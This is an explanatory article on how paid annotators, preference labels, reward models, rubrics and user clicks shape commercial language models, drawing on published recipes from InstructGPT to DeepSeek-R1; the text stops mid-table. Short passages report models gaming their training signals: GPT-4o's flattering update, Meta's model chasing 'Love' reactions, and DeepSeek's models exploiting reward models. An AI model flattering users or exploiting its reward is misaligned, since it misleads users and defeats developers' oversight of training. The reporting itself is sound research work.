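# Human Feedback and Paid Annotators in the Training of Commercial Language Models

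## Where people enter the training of a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes text and produces a likely continuation. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sell access to these models or build them into products like chat assistants and coding tools. A model counts as commercial if a company does either of these things, even if outsiders can download its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts).

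Building a language model takes computer chips, a vast amount of text and a lot of paid human work. Annotators write example answers, compare the model's answers, set tasks and write the criteria for grading them. Many work through data vendors, which recruit annotators and sell their work to AI developers. The term "human data" covers everything that companies pay people to make or judge for a model. "Human feedback" is a narrower term for people's judgments of a model's outputs, which developers use as a signal in training.

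Companies publish little about their use of human feedback and paid annotators, so it is hard to know how widely commercial models depend on them. People also misunderstand one another when discussing the subject, because annotators do different jobs at different stages of training.

### From raw text to an assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows how two related models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that had gone through only the first stage of training, named George W. Bush and then continued onto other topics, including an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which researchers built by training the same base model further, treated the prompt as a question and stopped after answering it in two sentences,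 which named Bush and dated his two terms from January 20, 2001 to January 20, 2009.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge corpus of web pages, books and code. People wrote most of that text, though hardly any of them wrote it for this purpose. Human judgment can also enter when the developer decides which text to keep. One way to remove the web's many junk pages is to train a small classifier on pages that forum users voted up, or that hired annotators labelled as good, and then run it on everything else. A few thousand votes or labels can shape a corpus of trillions of tokens this way. These votes and labels are not human feedback in the sense above, because nobody has yet judged anything the model produced. Writing the corpus does not count either, since by that standard every language model would be trained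 on human feedback.

Post-training is everything after pretraining, and it turns a text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides its process the same way and describes post-training as the step that integrates human feedback.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The model still predicts the next token, but now it trains on chosen pairs of prompts and answers, and the developer masks the prompt so that the model learns only to produce the answer. An answer that a person wrote for this purpose is called a demonstration. For the 2006 prompt, an annotator might type the two sentences that Tülu 3 eventually gave, or shorten a rambling draft from the model. With enough such examples, the model learns the format of question and reply.

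Annotators wrote most of the demonstrations in early recipes, such as the one OpenAI published for InstructGPT in 2022, but that has changed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes fine-tuning its chat models on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", but gives no figure for the split. Lambert judges that models have largely taken over this job because a strong model now writes better answers at scale than most people can, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. So a fine-tuning stage is poor evidence that annotators wrote anything for it.

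### Preference labels and the reward model

Demonstrations are limited because somebody has to be able to write a good answer. Telling a better answer from a worse one is easier, for people and for models, and preference labelling takes advantage of that. The developer has the fine-tuned model produce two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. Suppose answer A is the short reply about Bush, and answer B gives the same fact at the end of a paragraph on the 2006 midterm elections. The annotator picks A. Both answers are correct, and the label records only that A is better than B. A label is still informative when both answers are wrong.

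Annotation methods vary between projects. Some early projects had annotators mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced each mark to a simple choice before training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for Meta's social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators either read a finished conversation and judged its last reply, or chatted with the character themselves and judged every turn. They ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, rewrote poor ones, and flagged needless refusals and stock phrases. The team also discarded pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emoji, so that the scoring model would not learn to reward those features.

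Training generates too many answers for people to judge each one, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to score them in the annotators' place. The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, with a small added layer that outputs one number instead of the next word. Nie and colleagues started theirs from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

Fitting it takes a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is written as the exponential of a score r, the rule becomes:

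P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding ten to every score in the system would leave every prediction as it was.

Say the reward model currently gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and the sigmoid of 1.0 is 0.73, so the model puts the chance that an annotator will choose A at 73 percent. Training then compares this prediction with what the annotator did. The measure of error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

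loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chose B, to which the model had given a probability of only 27 percent, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The strength of the adjustment to the gap between the scores is proportional to the probability the model gave the answer the annotator rejected, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. When the annotator chooses A, the gap widens a little. If it grew to 2.0, the probability of A would be 0.88 and the loss for that choice would be 0.13. Over many thousands of labels, these small corrections produce a model whose scores roughly predict which answer annotators would pick, including for prompts no annotator saw.

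The rule is a simplification because it places every answer on a single scale, whereas annotators disagree, tire, and change their minds after a few hundred comparisons. The fitted scores average over these inconsistencies. They also reflect any biases the annotators shared, such as a preference for long or flattering answers.

A reward model extends the effect of each human label, which matters when assessing how widely developers use human feedback. An annotator makes a choice once, and the reward model then applies a similar judgment to every answer that the training run generates. A small number of labels can therefore set the direction of the whole stage, even alongside a large amount of machine-generated data.

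### Three ways to use a preference

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the developer gives the model a prompt, has it write several answers, scores each with the reward model, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The developer then repeats the process with new prompts. Without a constraint, this process finds answers whose scores are too high, because the reward model is only an approximation. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that training maximizes the average score minus a constant, β, times the drift. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point.

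Direct preference optimization, which researchers published in 2023, uses the same labels and skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Its inventors showed that, for the penalized objective just described, the best possible model and the reward determine each other, so a model's own probabilities can serve as its scores. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and computes, for each labelled pair:

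gap = β × [log(p(A) / p₀(A)) − log(p(B) / p₀(B))]

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and p₀ is the probability from the frozen copy. The gap replaces r(A) − r(B) in the Bradley-Terry loss. If β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of A by 6 and lowered that of B by 4, the gap is 0.1 × (6 + 4) = 1.0, which gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31, as before. A recipe with no reward model may therefore depend on annotators' choices just as much as classic RLHF does.

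Rejection sampling is simpler still. The model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adds the best ones to the fine-tuning data. Nie and colleagues combined rejection sampling with supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning in one development cycle.

Preference labels also become less useful as models change. They help most when annotators compare answers from the model in training or a closely related one, because each model makes its own characteristic mistakes. Lambert treats this as common wisdom among developers, though it is little documented. If it holds, a developer that relies on human preferences has a reason to buy new labels for each generation of models.

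### Automatic checks and rubrics

Code can check some answers without a judge. If a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a few lines of code can look for 77 in its reply and return a reward of 1 if it is there and 0 if not. For a programming task, the code runs the model's program against a set of tests. Rewards of this kind are called verifiable rewards, and since late 2024 they have driven much of the progress in mathematics and coding. A check for Bush's name could score answers to the 2006 prompt in the same way, but it would pass the rambling answer as well as the concise one.

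With a verifiable reward, no person judges the output, but people may still have written the problem, worked out the reference answer or designed the tests. On hard material, this is expert work. Tasks must also be of the right difficulty, because a model that always succeeds or always fails gets the same reward for every attempt and learns nothing from comparing them. According to Lambert, demand for human data outside preference labelling now centres on prompts and on tasks at the edge of what models can do.

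Many requests have no single right answer, but some answers are still better than others. For these requests, developers have turned to rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, often with weights. Lambert reprints a rubric with ten criteria for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit on ancient mysteries. Some criteria are close to checkable, such as whether the answer lists exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period. Others are matters of taste, such as whether the language stimulates curiosity. During training, another model marks whether each answer meets each criterion.

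*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for turning those marks into one reward. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for a desirable property and negative for a fault. The formula adds the weights of the desirable properties an answer has to the absolute weights of the faults it avoids, then divides the total by the sum of all absolute weights. Suppose a rubric for the 2006 prompt assigns 5 to naming Bush, 3 to giving the dates of the presidency, and −2 to including irrelevant material. An answer that names Bush, omits the dates and stays on the subject gets (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. The same answer with added material about plant breeders gets 5 / 10 = 0.5.

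Rubrics and automatic checks work well together. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that mark down faulty reasoning in mathematical solutions even when the final answer is right.

Either people or models can write the criteria in a rubric. An expert can draft them by hand, and developers buy rubrics from vendors. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model drafts the criteria from a question and a reference answer, sorting them into essential, important, optional and pitfall items. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models propose criteria independently, and a further step merges the proposals into one list. When a company reports training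 on rubrics, it therefore discloses a method of grading but not whether a person wrote any of the criteria.

### Feedback from users

Users of chat products, like annotators, judge answers. They can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and sometimes they are asked to choose the better of two answers shown side by side. These judgments are also human feedback, and the developer does not have to pay for them.

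OpenAI has described one case where training on user feedback went wrong. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too flattering. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first notice, mentioned that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to teach its models how to apply their written principles. In a longer account, OpenAI explained that the update had added a new reward signal based on those clicks. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believed that its combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This account is good evidence that user clicks were used in the reinforcement learning of a major commercial model, but OpenAI did not say in it whether the main signal was based on the work of paid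 annotators.

Researchers at Meta have tried something similar. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will give an answer a "Love" reaction. Training with this reward produced more Love reactions but also answers designed to attract them, so the team had to balance it against rewards for helpfulness and safety. Nie and colleagues tested five signals from users, found them noisy even after heavy filtering, and kept two: whether the user was likely to continue the conversation, and whether the user was likely to give a thumbs up. They used those two only to help select fine-tuning examples. Labels from trained, paid annotators remained the primary reward, even though the product had millions of users.

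### Developer, vendor, subcontractor, annotator

Some developers employ annotators directly. More often, the developer decides what it needs and signs a contract with a data vendor. The vendor may recruit people through its own online platform or hand part of the job to a subcontractor, such as an outsourcing firm or a staffing agency. The annotator may be a clerk on an hourly wage or a physician working a few hours in the evening.

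Lambert has described dealings between developers and data vendors from the buyer's side. After signing a contract, the two firms agree on instructions, which are long documents full of corner cases and priorities. A typical smaller contract for preference data is worth around half a million dollars and lasts six weeks. The vendor delivers a batch each week, the developer trains on it and reports back, and the instructions change accordingly. Much of the early data is discarded. By the fourth or fifth week the data should be visibly improving the model, but sometimes it never does. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that no final model uses.

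Spending on human data shows that a developer wanted it, but not which model, if any, was trained on it. Lambert reports that some vendors have named customers they had never worked with, so a company's logo on a vendor's website is weak evidence by itself that the company is a customer.

Outsiders know little about how human feedback gets from annotators to developers, and the people involved often know only about the parties they deal with directly. A developer may never learn who labelled its data, and the vendor that supplied the data may not know how it was used. An annotator often sees only two anonymous answers in a task window, under a project name that identifies neither the client nor the model. Vendors' default terms often forbid buyers to publish the data, and developers regard their human data as a competitive advantage that rivals could copy if they knew how it was produced.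 According to Lambert, as of 2026 no openly released model comes with all of its human preference data and a description of how its makers collected it. The balance between human and AI judgments in the training of the newest commercial models is unknown outside the companies.

### What the question means

Whether most commercial language models use human feedback depends on what counts as use and on what one counts to establish a majority.

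An imaginary developer licensed a base model to build a model named Heron. It fine-tuned the base model on a million answers from another company's chatbot, which that company had trained on annotators' preference labels. The developer then used reinforcement learning on 20,000 programming tasks with automatic tests. Contract programmers, hired through a vendor, had written 5,000 of those tasks. To improve Heron's tone, the developer had an AI judge compare pairs of answers, and no person compared Heron's answers for training at any stage.

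| What counts as using human feedback | Does Heron? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels from people, collected for this model or its developer's earlier ones | No | An AI judge made all the comparisons |
| Any human data made for the model | Yes | Contract programmers wrote a quarter of the programming tasks |
| Human feedback that arrives through another model | Yes | The chatbot that wrote its fine-tuning answers had learned from annotators' choices |

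The top two rows cover direct use, in which people did the work for this model or for its developer's line of models. The bottom row covers inherited use, in which human judgments influence the model only through another model's outputs or scores. Someone who thinks of RLHF as it was in 2022 will say that Heron was trained without human feedback. An economist studying the demand for annotators would count Heron as part of that demand. A critic worried about whose tastes these systems reflect would find those tastes in Heron too, passed on indirectly through another model.

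Small changes to the example change the answer. If the developer adds a thumbs-up button and trains on the clicks, Heron uses human feedback in the literal sense, but the developer employs no annotators to give it. If the developer scores Heron with a reward model it fitted to annotators' choices for a previous product, the use is direct, because the labels belong to the same line of models, even though they are years old. Testing is a harder case, because annotators who rate a finished model supply no training signal but may still affect which version is released. Meta's team compared candidate versions in side-by-side human evaluations before launch, and when a company uses such comparisons to choose a release, the raters help decide what the public gets.

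"Most" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to models, developers or the amount of use. In a hypothetical market of ten companies, nine sell one model each, built the way Heron was. The tenth sells five models, trains all of them on preference labels from its own annotators, and handles 80 percent of the world's conversations with AI. If only preference labels count as human feedback, 5 of the 14 models (36 percent) and 1 of the 10 developers use it, but 80 percent of conversations are with a model trained on it. If any human data counts, all three figures are 100 percent.

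The number of models is the easiest of these measures to distort, because anyone may take a model with downloadable weights, alter it slightly and sell the result. If a hundred firms did this with one of the tenth company's five models, and each copy counted as trained on the original's labels, the share of models would rise from 36 to 92 percent even though annotators had made no new judgments.

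## Training recipes published before 2025

Between 2019 and 2024, OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA published papers that explain where people contributed to the training of particular models, often with counts. Newer models have long since replaced the ones described, but the papers are still among the few sources that let outsiders trace, with figures, how human judgments were used in a commercial training run.

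### Votes and filters in pretraining

OpenAI wanted to train GPT-2, released in 2019, on web pages that people had found worth reading. Paying people to sort a full crawl of the web would have cost far too much, so the team relied on the votes of Reddit users. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes how they collected the pages behind outbound Reddit links that had earned at least 3 karma (upvotes minus downvotes). That gave 45 million links. After removing duplicates and cleaning the text, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes, which they named WebText. The team acknowledged that reaching this low threshold might only mean people found a link funny.

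The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describes how OpenAI applied this kind of judgment to far more text. OpenAI filtered Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to keep the pages that most resembled a set of curated sources. This cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), outside researchers rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description. Their version is a simple statistical classifier that uses short sequences of words. It was trained with Wikipedia, books and an open copy of WebText as good examples and random Common Crawl pages as bad ones, and it sorted 91.7 percent of its test text correctly.

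Reddit votes affected GPT-3 twice, once through an expanded WebText in the training mix and once through a filter that favoured similar pages. OpenAI also sampled its preferred sources more often during training. The expanded WebText held 19 billion of roughly 500 billion available tokens, under 4 percent, but made up 22 percent of the tokens used in training. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a research project on pretraining data, still used votes as a signal of quality, training filters on forum posts paired with their top-voted answers.

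*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta also used a model to judge training data. The company wrote down its requirements for a good document and prompted Llama 2's chat model to decide whether web pages met them. It then trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce these judgments, because running the chat model over the whole web would have been too slow and costly. Separate classifiers, also trained on Llama 2's labels, identified pages with code or mathematical reasoning. When it announced the first Llama 3 models, Meta (2024) called earlier Llama models "surprisingly good at identifying high-quality data".

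Reddit votes are not human feedback in the strict sense, but the Llama 3 filter comes closer. Annotators' preferences had shaped the chat model that picked the pages, so their work may have had a small influence on the next model's pretraining. The connection is weak, though, because Meta's staff wrote the requirements and the chat model only applied them.

### InstructGPT: forty contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), known as the InstructGPT paper, is the clearest early account of post-training. It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data vendor. It screened candidates on how well they agreed with researchers about sensitive text and about which answers were better, and on how well they answered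 sensitive prompts themselves. Most of those hired were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia.

Their work went into two of the three datasets:

- The fine-tuning set had 12,725 training prompts with demonstrations. Contractors had written 11,295 of the prompts and OpenAI's customers the rest. This overstates the writing somewhat, because the team built several training examples out of some instructions by reshuffling the sample questions and answers that came with them.
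- The reward model set had 33,207 training prompts, four fifths of them from customers. For each one, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers.
- The reinforcement learning set had 31,144 customer prompts and no human labels. The model wrote answers and the reward model scored them.

Ranking several answers to each prompt produced many more labels than there were prompts. Ranking four answers gives 6 comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the 33,207 prompts yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. To save money, most were judged by only one contractor each.

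OpenAI's contractors often disagreed when choosing between two options. Those who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, and a separate group that OpenAI hired only to test the results agreed 77.3 percent of the time. Chance alone would give about 50 percent. A reward model fitted to such labels can't predict them correctly much more often than the annotators agree with one another, and OpenAI's model predicted the company's own annotators' choices 72.4 percent of the time.

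Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, annotators chose InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

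OpenAI trained InstructGPT on these annotators' preferences and then had them evaluate it, which could have biased the results in its favor. The separate test group partly addresses this concern, since its members had produced no training data and preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But they came from the same vendors, and OpenAI wrote the instructions for everybody. A second result is harder to attribute to this bias. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, and annotators preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78 and 79 percent of the time. The public collections were much bigger than OpenAI's set of demonstrations, but they leaned towards tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification, whereas most customers wanted the model to write something or come up with ideas.

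### Llama 2: from writing to comparing

A year later Meta collected more human data, in a different mix. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company first fine-tuned on public instruction data, then got better results by setting aside millions of those examples and using a few thousand carefully written by its vendors' annotators. It stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540.

Meta stopped paying annotators to write more demonstrations partly because, in a test of 180 examples, the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators' answers to the same prompts. It moved the effort to preference labels and collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration. It added roughly 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, about a million of them from Stack Exchange, a network of sites where users vote on answers to questions.

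Annotators wrote a prompt, saw answers from two versions of the model, picked one and rated how much better it was. Meta collected the labels in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model. It wanted fresh comparisons before each round because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly once the chat model's answers no longer resemble those annotators saw. This is published evidence for what Lambert reports as common wisdom among developers, that preference labels become less useful over time. The reward models were still improving with more labels when the paper came out.

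The reward model for helpfulness picked the annotators' choice in only 63 percent of Meta's own test comparisons. Its accuracy was 81 percent where annotators had called one answer significantly better and 55 percent where they had barely seen a difference. Meta argued that the clear cases matter most. In the first four rounds, Meta used reward model scores for rejection sampling, with only the 70-billion-parameter model generating candidate answers. Meta trained the smaller Llama 2 chat models on the larger model's answers, so the annotators' choices influenced them indirectly.

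### Llama 3: more labels and fewer human answers

For Llama 3, Meta collected new preference labels and fine-tuning data in each of six rounds. Annotators held conversations with the models and compared two answers at every turn. They could then improve the preferred answer by editing it or telling the model what to fix, which produced a ranking of three answers. Meta kept only the pairs in which the annotator had rated one answer "better" or "significantly better" than the other.

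Meta used all the surviving labels to train the reward model, and also used the newest batches for direct preference optimization. For fine-tuning, the latest chat model generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt from the annotation project, and the reward model picked the best. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* states that most of the training data at this stage came from models.

"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" breaks down the preference data by subject (82 percent was general English) but gives only percentages, not totals. Meta's model card for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models of April 2024 reports "over 10M human-annotated examples" in the fine-tuning data, along with public instruction sets, but doesn't define an example. If an example is roughly a comparison or a demonstration, Meta used about seven times as much human data as for Llama 2. If Meta counted each turn of a conversation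 separately, as the paper does for preference data, the amount of annotation work may have grown by less than that.

Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples, citing lower cost and freedom from the limits of annotators' expertise. Training the largest model on its own unchecked answers had not helped and sometimes made it worse. For about a million of the examples, the developers therefore ran the code, passed any errors back to the model for correction, and kept only the dialogues that passed every check. The model also wrote the tests, which left little for annotators to do in this part of the recipe.

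### Nemotron-4 340B: about 20,000 human items

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (June 2024) says that models generated over 98 percent of the data used in alignment, its term for supervised fine-tuning and preference training together. People supplied about 20,000 items. Half were for supervised fine-tuning, and the rest made up HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers that people had scored for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

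Those 10,000 scored items trained the reward model, which NVIDIA then used for most quality judgments. It filtered out weak synthetic dialogues before fine-tuning, and it ranked pairs of answers for the preference stage when no reference answer or automatic check could decide between them. NVIDIA had first used an ordinary language model to compare the answers. It switched to the reward model because, on a public test of pairs that are hard to tell apart, the language model was right 54 percent of the time, close to chance, and the reward model was right 87 percent of the time.

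The synthetic sets were about 800,000 coding examples, 200,000 general examples, and two preference sets of 160,000 and 300,000. They total about 1.46 million items, of which 20,000 is 1.4 percent, consistent with the headline figure. The recipe also used human work beyond those 20,000 items. NVIDIA took in outside datasets, at least one of which it describes as human annotated, and prompts that real people had typed into chatbots. The first generator of synthetic answers was Mixtral, a chat model from the French company Mistral, so the recipe also drew indirectly on whatever human feedback had gone into that model.

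| Model | Answers people wrote | Judgments people made | Data from models |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 12,725 training examples | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers for 33,207 prompts | Answers to 31,144 prompts in reinforcement learning |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 27,540 | 1,418,091 comparisons, plus about 1.5 million from public sets | Top-scoring answers from the 70B model |
| Llama 3 (April 2024 release) | Part of "over 10M human-annotated examples" | Part of the same total | Most of the post-training data, according to the later paper |
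| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | About 10,000 | About 10,000 scored items | Over 98 percent of the alignment data |

The rows use different units, so the table doesn't reliably show who bought the most labour. Ranking nine answers takes longer than choosing between two, and a Llama 3 "example" could be a choice or a written answer.

### Why share is a poor measure of influence

InstructGPT was fine-tuned on human demonstrations, while over 98 percent of Nemotron's alignment data was synthetic. The percentages in the table measure who produced the text, but not whose judgment decided which text the model learned from, so they don't show that people left the process.

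Suppose a developer buys 10,000 preference labels and trains a reward model on them. The developer then generates 20 answers to each of 100,000 prompts with its language model and keeps the highest-scoring answer to each for fine-tuning. No person wrote any of the 100,000 answers in the fine-tuning set, but the reward model scored all two million candidates using a rule learned from the annotators' labels. If the annotators had preferred shorter answers, the developer would have ended up with a different set.

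InstructGPT hedged too much, and sometimes gave several possible answers to a question with an obvious one. Ouyang and colleagues suspected their own instructions, which told annotators to reward humility about what one knows. The annotators did so, and the reward model learned to do the same for answers no annotator had seen.

Human annotations made up 2.4 percent of Llama 3's multilingual fine-tuning data, but that figure leaves out most of the annotators' effect on the mix. Another 18.8 percent consisted of answers that a reward model, trained on annotators' preferences, had picked through rejection sampling. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the amount of human work probably grew while its share of the data fell, because synthetic data grew faster.

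Meta said that the quality of prompts and preference rankings had "an outsized influence" on its finished models, and it credited some of its biggest gains to careful checking of annotations. Meta was describing its own work and gave no measurement of these effects, but experiments elsewhere are consistent with its account. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024), researchers fine-tuned small models to check facts and answer questions, gradually replacing human-written examples with synthetic ones. Replacing the first 90 percent often reduced accuracy less than replacing the last 10 percent. Models trained on data that was only 2.5 percent human-written outperformed those trained on purely synthetic data. These were narrow tasks with small models, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a chat assistant.

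A small number of human labels can have a large effect on a model, which may reduce demand for annotators. *ALMA* (2024) started from a Llama 3 base model and a small amount of human data, then ran eleven rounds of training on data the model had generated. The resulting model came close to Meta's own Llama 3 chat model on several tests with less than 1 percent of the usual annotations. If a few thousand good labels produce most of the improvement, a developer may not need ten million.

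The influence of human labels is also limited. Annotators who compare answers can choose only among answers the model can already write, and much of a reward model's skill comes from the pretrained model it is built on. NVIDIA built its reward model on a base with 340 billion parameters, and 10,000 scored items would have taught an untrained network very little. When code checks whether an answer is right, as in much of Llama 3's programming data, a low human share of the data may in fact mean low human influence.

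### How far the old recipes apply to current models

All four post-training recipes used human judgments of model outputs, and the three companies behind them intended the models for commercial use. These models are not a representative sample of the market, because two of the companies gave their weights away and the only closed model in the table, InstructGPT, dates from 2022. In the same year, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which replaced human labels about harmful answers with a model's judgments, so recipes already differed between companies.

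The papers also predate a large change in method. The recipes above centred on preference data, but DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made reinforcement learning on automatically checkable problems a standard part of post-training. A model sold in late 2026 may use ten times as many human comparisons as Llama 2 or hardly any, and readers cannot tell which from these papers. Developers' disclosure scores have also declined, which makes it harder to extend the series of counts.

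A company's reasons for publishing affect what it emphasizes. NVIDIA was promoting Nemotron as a tool for generating synthetic data, so it had reason to put the 98 percent figure in the abstract and the 20,000 human items further down. OpenAI was arguing for human feedback as a method. Both sets of figures look sound, but someone who read only one of the papers would get a different idea of how much annotators mattered than someone who read only the other.

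Developers may also use labels bought for one model to train later ones. In each round of Llama 3's training, Meta fitted the reward model to all the preference data it had collected so far. A developer that follows the same policy across model generations could still be training on choices that annotators made in 2023, even if it has since stopped buying new labels.

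## Training recipes published since 2025

Developers that release their models' weights usually publish a technical report too, and these reports are now the fullest public accounts of how companies train commercial models. Their emphasis has changed since Llama 2. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba write mostly about automatic checks and models that grade other models. They mention annotators only in scattered sentences, usually without numbers, so it takes close reading to find out what work people still do.

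### R1-Zero: five million answers and no annotators

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models, both trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, to test whether a model could learn to reason from automatic rewards alone. DeepSeek then built R1 for general use.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning. It gave the base model a question, told it to write out its reasoning before its answer, and scored the result with two rules of equal weight. The first rewarded accuracy, which code checked by comparing the final answer with a reference answer or by running the model's program against tests. The second rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right markers. Nobody judged the reasoning itself. DeepSeek used no reward models in this run because it had seen language models learn to exploit them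 in long training runs, and because retraining a reward model takes a lot of computing power.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. The model writes 16 answers, and the algorithm gives each one an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

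If all 16 answers have the right format and 4 are correct, the average accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and a wrong one gets about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

Each training step covered 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers. The 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million answers, all scored without an annotator. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the human competitors' average.

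People did write most of the questions, but hardly any of them wrote for DeepSeek. The company's reasoning data for reinforcement learning includes:

- 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions
- 17,000 programming-contest problems and 8,000 bugs taken from real software projects on GitHub
- 22,000 multiple-choice science questions
- 15,000 logic problems, some collected from the web and some generated by software

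Human data here means work that companies pay for, so an old exam question doesn't count. Contest websites keep their test cases private, so DeepSeek had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs to generate new ones for 7,655 problems, a job it might have paid programmers to do. The company discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, then chose the ones that caught mistakes in incorrect solutions.

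R1-Zero is strong evidence that a model can learn to solve hard problems with no annotators after pretraining. It may still have inherited some human feedback, because DeepSeek acknowledges that its pretraining pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero was also a poor product because it mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning, was hard to read, and was weak at writing and open-ended questions.

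### What annotators did for R1

To fix these problems, DeepSeek started again from the base model and had people help prepare the first training data. It collected thousands of reasoning prompts, had R1-Zero write several solutions to each, and kept the readable ones with correct answers. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then used these rewrites as examples to restyle more of the data, and people checked everything it produced.

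The annotators mainly changed the tone, since R1-Zero had already produced the solutions. R1's reasoning uses "I" more often than R1-Zero's, which tended to use "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek says it made this change for the product, because users find first-person reasoning more engaging, but warns that the style may also lead them to trust the model more than they should.

After fine-tuning on the restyled examples, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning again with an extra reward for sticking to one language. This reward is the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language, so for an English question, reasoning with 180 English words out of 200 would earn 0.9. The reward slightly lowered the model's scores, but DeepSeek kept it because people find the output easier to read. The developers wrote this human preference as a formula and used no labels for it.

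The next stage was a much larger round of fine-tuning, on 804,745 examples. The partly trained model generated about 627,000 of these, all reasoning examples. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the correct ones, sometimes using DeepSeek-V3, its existing chat model, to compare an answer with the reference. The other 178,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and some came from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data. For some of these tasks, DeepSeek-V3 added a chain of reasoning, and annotators checked the results for accuracy.

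DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the second and last round of reinforcement learning. To train a reward model for helpfulness, it had DeepSeek-V3 judge 66,000 pairs of answers four times each, with the answers in random order because AI judges can favor whichever comes first. DeepSeek averaged the four scores and dropped pairs whose scores were too close. It also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall. A second reward model, for safety, was trained on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek does not state whether people or models applied those labels.

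These rewards were active for only the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because the model started to exploit them when training went on longer. DeepSeek tested the model after each stage:

| Version | Training it had just received | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IFEval) | Chat quality (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning with rules only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
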